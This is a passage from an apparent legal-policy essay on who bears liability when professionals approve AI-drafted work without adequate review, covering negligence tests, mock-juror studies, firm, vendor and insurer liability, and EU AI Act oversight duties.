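Missing records may help a client more. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), the court judged a worker's evidence more generously because the employer had failed to take legally required noise measurements. But in a later case, *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the judge declined a patient's request to draw a conclusion from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz argues that a party who uses an opaque system and keeps no record of its output should not benefit from the resulting confusion. That would help a client show that nobody checked the work, but it would help less with causation unless the lost material might have contained a warning that a careful reviewer would have noticed.

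Invented citations raise none of these difficulties. A lawyer can look up *El Gendi* in a couple of minutes, so a careful check would almost certainly expose it, and no defendant could seriously argue otherwise. The sanctions cases are therefore also unrepresentative because they overwhelmingly involve the errors that are easiest to find, which gives the impression that a careless signer always gets caught. A signer who misses a subtle mistake in a groundwater model has a much better defence, but an embarrassing one, because she has to tell the court that even a careful review by her would probably have missed it.

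### When a check is worth making

American lawyers often explain negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept an attendant on board. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Omitting the precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*. The formula is not part of English law, but Berz notes that English judges weigh risks this way without mathematics.

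The expected saving from a review is the chance that the draft contains an error, times the chance that the reviewer finds it, times the loss it would cause. Suppose one lease report in a hundred contains an error that would cost the client $1 million, and a proper review takes two hours at $300 an hour.

| Chance that the review finds the error | Expected loss avoided | Is it careless to skip a $600 review? | Can the client prove causation? |
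|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $300 | No | No |
| 10% | $1,000 | Yes | No |
| 40% | $4,000 | Yes | No |
| 70% | $7,000 | Yes | Yes |

The review is worth its cost once it has a 6% chance of finding the error, but a lawyer who skips it owes no damages unless that chance exceeds 50%. Between those two figures, she is careless under the law but not liable. At 40%, each skipped review saves $600 of her time and costs clients an average of $4,000. Negligence claims are supposed to make her pay for the losses she causes, but in this range the threat of one does not deter her, though discipline and reputation still may.

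The formula can also excuse skipped checks. If a better AI system makes a serious error in only one report in 2,000, even a perfect review avoids just $500 of expected loss, less than its $600 cost. Under Hand's test, the lawyer could then approve reports unread. That argument is reasonable for low-stakes work if the client knows the reports are unread, but weak when the client has paid for two hours of checking. It also conflicts with *Ayinde*, which requires lawyers to check AI research however unlikely an error is.

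Whether a hurried approval is negligent depends heavily on which precaution the court considers. Confirming that every case cited in a brief exists might take ten minutes and cost $50. If one brief in a thousand contains an invented case and the consequences would cost $100,000, the check avoids almost $100 of expected loss, more than it costs. A lawyer could therefore have no excuse for skipping this check, even if they were justified in not spending another two days testing the brief's reasoning.

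### Oversight that nobody could carry out

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, published in the digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Htin argues that the law requires human oversight without making sure that the human is capable of it. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Htin thinks that ordering a person to do something people cannot reliably do is in effect ordering a breach of duty. The person then becomes a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for a badly designed system. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Uber settled with the victim's family.

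Htin then applies Hand's formula to a hospital with an AI tool that detects tumours from pixel patterns that no human can see. A doctor cannot verify such a finding by looking harder, so the burden of checking it "approaches infinity". The formula then either cannot be applied or implies the doctor was not negligent, because nobody is negligent for omitting an impossible precaution. Htin adds that courts that cannot say what a reasonable reviewer should have done may rely on hindsight and infer from the accident that somebody was careless.

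Calling the burden infinite is an exaggeration. A doctor who cannot see the pattern can order a different scan or a biopsy, and a lawyer who cannot judge the groundwater pages can hire a hydrogeologist. Suppose the hydrogeologist charges $8,000 and catches nine errors in ten, one such analysis in twenty is badly wrong, and a mistake would cost the client $2 million. Spending the $8,000 then avoids $90,000 of expected loss, and the lawyer would be negligent for approving pages she should have sent to somebody else. Htin's argument is stronger where no second test exists or where the reviewer has no power to order one, as with an employee who has thirty seconds per file and no budget for an expert opinion.

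Htin would define the burden as a set of duties that a court can verify. An organisation that puts a person in charge of checking AI output would have to design the task around what people can do. It might require a judge to write down reasons before seeing a computer's risk score, display a warning when the system is working outside the range of its training data, and train staff on cases in which the system fails. An organisation that skipped these steps to save money would be negligent. Htin would also require developers to prove that their systems are robust, and both developers and organisations to monitor and report failures. These are proposals, and no court has adopted them as a package. But the duty to design the task well could already help a claimant, because an expert can testify about what a reasonable employer would have built without having to guess what one tired reviewer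 might have noticed.

### What mock jurors think of the reviewer

English judges decide professional negligence claims without a jury. In the United States, juries often decide whether a professional was careless. Researchers have begun to ask ordinary people about AI, using short hypothetical cases because few real ones have reached a verdict.

In a study published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two cases, one in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed and one in which a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that just over 56% sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case when the description did not mention AI. Half did when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI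 system had found it.

Information about the tool's mistakes softened these judgements. Some participants learned the AI system's *false omission rate*, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. When both the system and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants this rate reduced support for the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic until they learn how often it fails.

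A second experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, used the same brain-bleed case but varied how the radiologist worked. In the case, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI system correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient receives a clot-dissolving drug and suffers permanent brain damage. The study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 282 participants read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI result. In the other, he read it first without AI and again after seeing the AI result.

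Of the 142 people who read that the radiologist looked at the images once, 106 (74.7%) found that he had failed in his duty of care, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who read that he looked twice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says the first group was almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but the counts give about 41%. The gap was 22 percentage points, though the sample was small and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33. Even so, that is a large effect for one extra step that changed nothing for the patient. With two readings, the radiologist who contradicted a correct AI system did about as well as the one in the earlier study who had no AI, although comparing separate experiments is risky.

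The participants seem to have cared whether the radiologist had formed his own view. The experiment cannot quite establish this, because the second version both added a reading and placed one before the AI result. Two quick readings after the AI result might not have swayed them. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice will take longer, so a hospital would need more of its radiologists' time to gain the legal protection.

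These findings fit the hurried approval only loosely. The radiologist in the Nature Health study overrode an AI system that was right, while the signer in the warehouse case accepted one that was wrong. The closest match is the NEJM AI version in which both the system and the radiologist missed the bleed. The system's agreement, if anything, helped the radiologist slightly, but he had opened the scan and misread it, whereas a hurried approver may click "approve" without opening it.

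*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people judge doctors who accept AI advice and whose patient then comes to harm. The patient, Ella, has ovarian cancer, and the hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice. In every version the treatment harms her, and participants were told that causation was undisputed. They rated whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

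| Average rating of the doctor's decision | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 |

The German doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed experts. When the AI system recommended the unusual dose, all three groups gave statistically equivalent ratings to accepting and rejecting it. The American results repeat those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, a 2021 study of 2,000 American adults by Kevin Tobia and two colleagues. The newer answers date from 2023 and 2024, so attitudes may have changed since.

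These experiments suggest that a professional who goes along with an AI system is safer in front of a jury than one who contradicts it. Grayson Baird, who worked on both of the radiology studies, told Penn State that radiologists have every incentive not to disagree with the AI, because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". The patient then has to go through extra scans and worry. The legal risk of disagreeing gives reviewers another reason, besides the psychological ones, to approve output too readily.

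No participants in these studies learned how carefully the doctor had considered the advice he accepted. An experiment on hurried approvals would keep the wrong advice and the injury the same, but some participants would learn that the doctor had spent twenty minutes on the advice and others that the log showed ten seconds. Given the double-reading result, participants would probably judge the ten-second doctor more harshly. Nobody knows how much more harshly, or whether a real jury would react the same way after days of expert testimony and deliberation.

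### Liability for not following a better AI

If AI systems are more accurate than professionals, a patient might complain that the doctor did not use one, or used one and ignored it. Berz quotes scholars who predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would come to require doctors to use machines that are demonstrably better at diagnosis. The patient could cite plenty of evidence that AI is better. In one study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the doctors, and mixed groups of people and AI did better still.

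Berz argues that English law imposes no general duty to use or follow a more accurate system. Negligence depends on what was reasonable for the particular doctor and patient, and a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a good specialist. It may also do worse for people with rare conditions or from groups that barely appear in its training data. In Berz's view, a duty arises only if regulators have approved the device for that use and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the English health service, has endorsed it. Doctors must also know its limits in advance and be able to understand, in clinical terms, why it made a particular recommendation.

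Once those conditions hold, a doctor who departs from the recommendation should expect to explain why. Good reasons could include that the patient refused or falls outside the group the developers designed the tool for, but general unease about computers would not be enough. This is an argument about how courts should extend *Bolam* and *Bolitho*, and judges have yet to rule on it. It covers only systems that analyse medical data, not generative ones that draft reports.

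An ignored warning looks worse afterwards than it did at the time. Berz gives the example of a breast-cancer test that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women, in a group where 1% have the disease. Out of 1,000 women, the test flags 9 of the 10 with cancer and 89 of the 990 without it, so only 9 of the 98 flagged women, about 9%, have cancer. A doctor who treats such a flag as probably false is correct about the odds, although she should normally still investigate it. The mock jurors in the radiology experiments read only about a patient for whom the flag was right. A jury in a real trial also hears only about such a patient, so defendants have good reason to put the tool's error rates in evidence.

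A doctor who follows the AI system may also be negligent. Berz considers a doctor who stops investigating because an endorsed tool has failed to flag a brain tumour. This reliance appears reasonable unless the doctor ignored the tool's stated limits or symptoms that suggested a tumour. Blind reliance on a result that nobody can explain may itself be a breach. A hurried doctor risks liability whether she follows the tool or overrides it, because she has not examined the patient closely enough to know whether to trust it.

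Lawyers could face the same claim. The taskforce accepts in its statement that a professional may be liable for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have used it. Hughes-Williams and Brain point out that Vos raised this possibility in a March 2024 speech, and that it is unclear how such a standard would develop while firms differ so much in money, support and willingness to adopt the technology. Here too, the client would have to prove causation, by showing that the AI system would probably have found the problem and that a competent lawyer would have acted on the finding.

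AI checking tools could eventually make lawyers liable for more hurried approvals. Suppose a second AI system can compare a report with the lease for $5, and it catches 90% of the kind of errors that a careful lawyer catches only 40% of the time. On Hand's test it is obviously worth running. If competent property lawyers come to use such tools routinely, a lawyer who doesn't is in breach, and the client can prove causation because the check she skipped would probably have caught the error. She could then owe the full $1 million for an error that used to cost her nothing because a careful reader would probably have missed it.

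## Who should bear the loss: the reviewer, the firm, the vendor or the insurer

The warehouse lawyer decided how long to spend on her report, but many reviewers can't. Suppose a firm sells one-page summaries of commercial leases, which an AI system drafts and a salaried property lawyer approves. The firm allows her ninety seconds for each, so she approves 320 in an eight-hour day. One summary omits a clause that lets the tenant end the lease early, and a client who relied on it loses $500,000. The AI system's vendor disclaimed responsibility for accuracy in its contract with the firm. The lawyer would probably have found the clause in a five-minute check, so causation is not in dispute.

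A liability rule decides who bears a loss that has already happened, and gives that person or company a reason to prevent the next one. The reviewer, the firm, the vendor and the insurer differ greatly in how much they can pay and in what they can do to prevent losses.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the term to the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Here the person protects the system, because blaming the operator preserves the system's reputation.

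One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. Yet the managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

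Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that public attention stopped with them and passed over the people who had designed the control room and skimped on maintenance. Her evidence comes from a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it shows how blame can fall on an operator but not how often it does.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, report that American judges regularly attribute liability for accidents involving robots to the human operator, rather than to the system or the people who designed or bought it. They also describe what they call the MABA-MABA trap, named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Regulators fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weakness without asking whether anyone could do so in that system.

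In their view, a person in the loop can legitimately be held responsible if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. The lease reviewer has all of these except time. She can reject a summary, open the lease and understand what it says, but she can't read the lease in ninety seconds.

Organisations also put people in the loop for reasons other than catching errors. Crootof and colleagues list several, including having somebody to hold accountable, protecting jobs and showing that something has been done about the risk. A ninety-second review is long enough to serve any of these purposes.

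### The case for personal liability

The usual argument for holding the reviewer liable is that nobody forced them to sign. A firm that sells AI lease summaries as lawyer-reviewed needs a lawyer's approval, which gives its lawyers some bargaining power. If they all refused to approve summaries at the pace the firm set, it would have to slow down. Personal liability gives them a reason to refuse. Without it, reviewers could excuse any careless approval by saying the firm set the pace, even if they had never asked for more time.

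This argument works well for a partner who controls her own workload, but much less well for an employee whom the firm can replace. Damages also do little to deter someone who could never pay them. Suppose one summary in 50,000 contains a $500,000 error, a ninety-second check catches 20% of such errors and a five-minute check catches 80%. The slower check avoids an average of $6 in losses per summary and takes another three and a half minutes, which cost $3.50 at $60 an hour, so it is clearly worth making. But if the reviewer has only $40,000 in savings, the slower check reduces her own expected loss by only 48 cents.

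The threat of losing her licence could give the reviewer a much stronger incentive. If losing it would cost her $1 million in future earnings, and she lost it for every missed error of this size, the slower check would be worth $12 to her. Regulators are nowhere near that strict. Even if they were, she would approve only 96 summaries a day at five minutes each, and the firm expects 320.

Clients can sometimes sue an employee personally, but they rarely do because the firm has more money. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), the English Court of Appeal held an employed surveyor personally liable for a careless house valuation after his firm's owner had gone bankrupt, leaving the buyer with nobody else worth suing.

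### What the firm answers for

An employer is *vicariously liable* for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was not at fault. If the reviewer was careless, the client can therefore recover the whole $500,000 from the firm. In theory the firm or its insurer could then claim the money back from her. The House of Lords allowed such a claim against a lorry driver in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), but British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct.

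Vicarious liability does not extend to an AI tool. According to Mishcon de Reya, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reasons that one party can be vicariously liable only for another person who is itself liable, and an AI system is not a person. If a trainee carelessly leaves out a clause, the trainee's fault is enough to make the firm pay, but if an AI system leaves it out, the client has to find a human fault. Slaughter and May note that an employer could still be vicariously liable for how an employee used the AI. Clients therefore have a reason to accuse the reviewer even if they think the firm is to blame, since proving the reviewer's fault may be the easiest way to recover money from the firm.

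They can instead argue that the firm itself was negligent in how it organised the work. The closest precedents are English hospital cases. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority* (1989), a hospital was split between two sites, and more than an hour passed between the births of twins while staff tried to get a suitable doctor to the mother. The second twin suffered brain damage. The Court of Appeal held the health authority liable because its system for summoning doctors had failed, whichever individual was at fault.

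The lease client could likewise argue that no competent firm would set a target of ninety seconds. It could support this with the target itself, the emails in which managers chose it and an expert's view of how long the work takes. The plaintiffs suing Cigna rely on the same kind of evidence. The firm's best defence would be that its clients knew how little checking they were paying for.

Some duties bind an organisation even if it took all reasonable care in choosing a tool. These *non-delegable duties*, which the taskforce added to its final statement, include a hospital's duty to its patients and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) gives the example of a National Health Service trust that cannot escape liability for a faulty diagnostic tool by blaming the developer, but may claim a contribution from the developer afterwards. A buyer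 of lease summaries probably has no such protection and would rely on the firm's contractual duty to take reasonable care.

A firm could avoid much of this by dropping the reviewer and selling the summaries as unchecked AI output. Slaughter and May report the taskforce's view that someone who simply passes on such output, with no knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. The client would then bear the loss, but would at least know that nobody had checked the summaries.

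### What the vendor disclaims

Vendors have so far stayed out of most of these disputes. Testudo, which underwrites AI liability insurance, told Insurance Insider US that claimants do not name legal AI vendors in negligence cases because the vendors pass the liability to the firms that use their tools (*Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks*). Tschider argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that contractual limits distance AI makers from the harm their products cause, and proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to the makers.

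*Cork v Smith* shows how hard it would be for a firm to recover money from an AI vendor. In that case, the AI program repeatedly warned the junior lawyer to check the rule it had invented. Gatehouse Chambers' *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026) predicts that a developer in that position would blame the user for ignoring the warnings and the firm for failing to supervise. The developer's terms of service would probably limit its liability as well. According to the article, a claim would probably fail on those facts, but only modest changes to them would be needed to make one viable.

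Warnings should carry less weight when they appear on every output. If the lease tool attaches "verify this output" to all 320 summaries, the warning doesn't help the reviewer decide where to spend her ninety seconds.

English courts can also override a liability cap. A supplier that uses its own standard terms normally has to show that the cap is reasonable. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996), a software error led a council to overestimate how many residents would pay a local tax, so it set the tax too low. The courts refused to enforce the supplier's £100,000 cap, partly because the supplier was insured for £50 million. A small law firm using a large vendor's standard terms could make a similar argument, though it would also have to prove that the vendor broke a promise or was careless. American courts are generally more willing to enforce caps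 between businesses.

### Product liability

Product liability often lets an injured person recover damages from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. In Britain it covers defective physical goods. Mills & Reeve report the taskforce's view that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 therefore does not cover most chatbots and other AI tools supplied as a service.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts may presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury or damage to property or data not used purely for professional purposes, so a company that loses $500,000 on a lease can recover nothing under the directive.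 The EU also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but has dropped it.

American product liability is mostly state law. Ramakrishnan writes that the common law of torts, the judge-made rules on civil wrongs, will largely govern the risk of physical injury from advanced AI until there is stronger regulation. Whether software counts as a product is still disputed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose son had killed himself to pursue claims that a chatbot app was defectively designed. A lease client would face another obstacle, since most states do not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses.

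The vendor of a medical tool is more exposed to liability because the tool's errors can injure people. In the United States, however, the *learned intermediary* doctrine often lets a manufacturer of drugs or medical devices meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. If courts apply this doctrine to AI, a vendor could rely on its warning to the doctor, leaving the doctor liable for the result.

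### Output that people can check

Vendors can do more than warn of errors. Raworth (2026), in *Legal AI vendors should share the verification burden*, accepts that lawyers must remain responsible for what they file, but thinks vendors should be responsible for making the work practical to verify. A tool should link each statement to its source in context. Links alone would not have revealed the missing lease clause, so the tool should also list the documents it could not read or did not search, and keep contradictions visible.

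Raworth co-founded a company that sells such a tool, so he has an interest in buyers agreeing with him, but the test he proposes is sensible. A firm would give the product an old matter whose gaps and conflicts the firm already knows, then measure what the product missed and how long the firm's lawyers took to reach work they were prepared to use. The lawyers' time would be more useful to a buyer than the time the product takes to write a draft. Raworth does not say what a vendor should pay if its design makes checking impractical, and without some financial consequence the responsibility he describes is mostly a selling point.

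### Which policies exclude AI

Professional liability insurance, which Americans often call errors and omissions (E&O) cover, pays when a client proves that a professional was careless. It is the policy that matters for the lease summary. Much of the news about AI exclusions concerns general liability insurance, which mainly covers injuries and property damage. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard exclusions for that market. One of them, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, when it arises out of generative AI. None of the three would affect a professional policy.

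Some insurers have gone further. Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion, for E&O and two other kinds of policy, bars claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI (Crawford, 2026, *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*). According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion also applies to a policyholder's failure to identify content that a third party produced with AI. A lawyer who has never used AI could therefore lose cover for failing to notice that a surveyor had used it.

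Insurance Insider US reported in May 2026 that another insurer, Hamilton, had used broad AI exclusions in professional policies since 2024. It also reported that brokers had seen sweeping exclusions in policies for lawyers, architects and medical facilities, though these were not yet widespread. Most errors and omissions (E&O) policies still did not mention AI, and some insurers had started to cover AI risks, but with a lower limit.

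Insurance policies that don't mention AI may still not pay for losses from unchecked output. ALPS Insurance, which insures American lawyers, explains in *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI* that malpractice policies typically do not exclude negligence involving generative AI. But they cover only "professional services", and an insurer could argue that a lawyer who blindly relied on a tool did not provide any. Deliberately accepting the output unchecked might also trigger the exclusion for intentional acts. In IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, an industry commentator named Burke similarly expects policies to pay where human oversight and review are in place.

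If courts accepted this argument, a client whose lawyer did only a nominal review could lose the insurance money as well as the benefit of a proper review. Courts have good reasons to reject it. People buy malpractice insurance to cover carelessness, and a policy that paid only when the lawyer had been careful would be nearly worthless. The lease reviewer was also acting as a lawyer when she approved the summary, and the client paid for her approval. An insurer would have a better case for denying coverage to someone who knowingly sold unread work as checked.

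Solicitors in England have more protection. Their firms must buy insurance that meets the Solicitors Regulation Authority's minimum terms, as the SRA's *Participating Insurer's Agreement* records. Under those terms, an insurer may exclude only the matters on the SRA's list, so it cannot simply add an exclusion like Berkley's to the compulsory cover.

### What insurers ask to see

In September 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA report highlights impact of artificial intelligence on international E&O market* announced guidance for underwriters, who decide whether to insure a firm and at what price. The guidance includes example questions about AI. According to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, underwriters have begun to ask for evidence of acceptable-use policies, staff training and procedures for human review. Today's Conveyancer's *AI is now a question on your PII proposal form* describes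 similar questions put to property lawyers.

One firm owner told the Law Gazette that they "couldn't believe the number of questions" about AI at renewal. But a broker quoted in another Law Gazette article said that insurers who ask about AI want a summary, not a forensic account. The questions are mostly about whether a firm has rules. The firm in the lease case could give reassuring answers to all of them if it had a written policy, trained its staff and sent every summary to a qualified lawyer. An underwriter would learn more by asking how many items each reviewer approves in an hour and how often they reject one.

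Insurers also worry about one flaw causing many claims. Francis-Pike and colleagues report that an underwriter may be willing to cover a person's failure to spot an AI error, but not a fault in the firm's own systems. The two are hard to separate when a reviewer misses the same fault repeatedly. Suppose the lease tool overlooks the same kind of clause for 40 clients, who lose $500,000 each, and the firm's policy pays up to $5 million for each claim after a $50,000 deductible. The insurer pays $18 million of the $20 million if the losses count as separate claims, but only $5 million if they count as one, which leaves the firm to pay the other $15 million.

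### Who pays the $500,000

The outcomes below assume that the firm's policy has the same $50,000 deductible and that the reviewer still has only $40,000. The split in the shared-fault row is invented.

| Rule | Who bears the loss | Whose behaviour it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reviewer is liable | Reviewer $40,000, client $460,000 | The reviewer's, within the firm's time limit |
| Firm is liable and uninsured | Firm $500,000 | The firm's |
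| Firm is liable and insured | Firm $50,000, insurer $450,000 | The firm's, if its premium depends on how it reviews |
| Firm is liable, but its policy excludes AI | Firm $500,000, or the client if the firm cannot pay | The firm's, unless it would go bankrupt anyway |
| Vendor is liable despite its disclaimer | Vendor $500,000 | The vendor's |
| Firm and vendor share fault 70:30 | Firm $350,000, vendor $150,000 | Both |
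| Nobody is liable | Client $500,000 | The client's, if it knows the risk |

Under present law, the firm's insurer would probably pay all but the deductible. The client gets its money, but the firm has little reason to slow down. A five-minute check costs the firm $3.50 per summary and avoids $6 in expected losses, but insurance covers 90% of those losses, so the firm saves only 60 cents. The insurer saves the other $5.40. It could offer part of that as a discount to firms that give reviewers five minutes per summary, leaving both better off. To do so, it would have to ask firms how long their reviewers get, verify the answer, and have data on claims. The market had no claims data on AI in mid-2025, so the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members' opinions instead.

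The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. In the lease case, that might be the vendor. Suppose it could spend $1 million on a feature that lists every clause missing from a summary, so that even a ninety-second check catches 60% of errors. Over a million summaries, the feature would cost $1 per summary and avoid $4 in losses per summary.

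That does not necessarily mean the vendor should pay the client. A firm that expects to pay for errors would spend an extra $2 per summary on the better tool if it could tell which one was better, and Raworth's test on old matters would help it find out. If buyers can't tell, making the vendor liable gives it a more direct reason to build the feature. But if the vendor paid for every error, the firm could shorten the reviewer's check to thirty seconds without bearing any of the loss. Shared fault avoids this by leaving each with part of the loss, and the Justice Speakers Institute thinks American comparative-fault rules can already divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. Lawyers and experts would then have to argue over the percentages, which is expensive for a $500,000 claim.

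The firm is the best party to bear the loss first, because it sets the pace of review, chooses the tool, buys the insurance and can negotiate with the vendor, and the client already has a contract with it. The reviewer should still answer to her regulator for what she controlled, for example if she approved summaries without opening them or told the client she had checked the whole lease when she had not. She did not control the ninety seconds allowed for review, but a regulator could fairly ask whether she told the firm it was too little.

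## Rules and practices that make a review possible to examine

If the lease reviewer told her firm that ninety seconds was too little time, she would need an email or a note to prove she had said so. Courts have in mind a signer who looked into the matter, was competent to judge it and can explain her approval, but an approval log is poor evidence of any of this. Some courts, regulators and legislatures have started to demand better evidence, and organisations can collect more of it without being required to.

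### Evidence that the signer looked

The easiest measure is to make the signer promise. Under Florida's Rule 2.515, people who sign a court filing already had to represent that they had read it and that, to the best of their knowledge, there were good grounds for it. The Florida Supreme Court's *In re Amendments* (2026) added that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", starting 15 June 2026. If that is untrue, a judge may impose anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer a chance to explain. The rule also applies to people without lawyers.

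The promise about good grounds depends on what the signer knew and believed, but the promise about citations does not. A lawyer who checked carefully and still missed an invented case has made a false representation, although a judge would presumably treat her more gently than one who never looked. On the same day, the court barred Florida's local courts from requiring filers to disclose their use of AI, as several had done. Naito would probably approve, since disclosure that nobody can verify does not reduce the number of filings that need checking. The next day, a federal judge asked for a similar change to the federal rule on signing court papers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI*.

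Florida's rule would not have helped the warehouse client, because the report never went to court. It is also unclear whether "accurately cited" covers a real case that does not support the argument, which was the problem in *Elden*. People sometimes sign promises without reading them. Dr Pauliah, for example, signed his declaration under penalty of perjury without reviewing it.

A limit on the number of items each person may approve makes time for review, but it does not prove that a review took place. If the lease firm capped its reviewer at 96 summaries a day, she would have five minutes for each. Counting items is crude because a summary of a ten-page lease takes less checking than a summary of a two-hundred-page one. Naito makes the same point about patents, where one application may have three claims and another fifty claims and eighty cited references. Naito proposes scoring each item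 by features that a clerk can count, such as pages and references, and capping the total score that enters review. In a simulation with assumed figures, this cap kept the load within capacity for a median of three years longer than better supervision alone. Most simulated runs lost that advantage if the cap's effect wore off within about six years.

Limits on the people who submit work are less effective. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five submissions for its 2027 meeting. The two previous meetings drew about 800 papers each, and the organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 likely this time, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. STOC's public list shows 1,665. There might have been more without the limit, but it doesn't restrict how many authors can submit.

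Planted errors provide the most direct evidence of how well a reviewer catches mistakes. The firm secretly alters some of the drafts, counts how many alterations the reviewer catches, and corrects the rest before the drafts go out. Airport security software does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her detection rate is about 70%. If she also finds seven real errors, there were probably about ten in total, so about three probably reached clients.

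Those estimates are rough. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from 48% to 85%, and even with 70 caught out of 100 it could be from 60% to 78%. A reviewer who sees 96 summaries a day, one in a hundred of them altered, would need about five months to see a hundred planted errors. The planted errors also have to be as hard to find as the real ones, because planting only easy ones, such as misspelt names, would make the catch rate look too high.

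A measured rate could also help a client in court. The hardest thing to prove is often that a careful review would have found the error. If the firm has tested its reviewers at five minutes per summary, the results are some evidence of what careful reviewers find.

### Choosing someone who is able to judge

Planted errors can also expose a reviewer who is careful but lacks the knowledge to check the output, since she will miss an altered groundwater figure however long she spends on it. Legislators have mostly tried to specify who should do the review.

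The European Union's AI Act divides this duty between the company that provides a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

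Neither duty applies yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, which include ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. A 2026 amendment postponed the dates, partly because the technical standards were late. Lawyers' lease reports are not on the high-risk list, so the duties would not help the warehouse client even once they apply.

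The duty about automation bias looks weak. A provider could try to satisfy it with an on-screen warning, and a regulator would struggle to prove that an overseer was unaware of the risk. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The doctors in the Pakistan trial had trained to evaluate AI output critically, but errors planted in ChatGPT's output still lowered their scores.

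Article 26 is more useful because a regulator can check a reviewer's qualifications and authority. Its list of what reviewers need does not mention time, although "support" could cover it. Companies may treat even this duty as paperwork. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. The Act also requires organisations to keep a system's automatic logs, but the minimum is six months, and people often sue years after the decision.

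A stricter provision applies to certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Separate verification matters because a second person who relies on the first adds almost nothing. Governments can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate, so the exception covers many of the cases where a false match would do the most harm.

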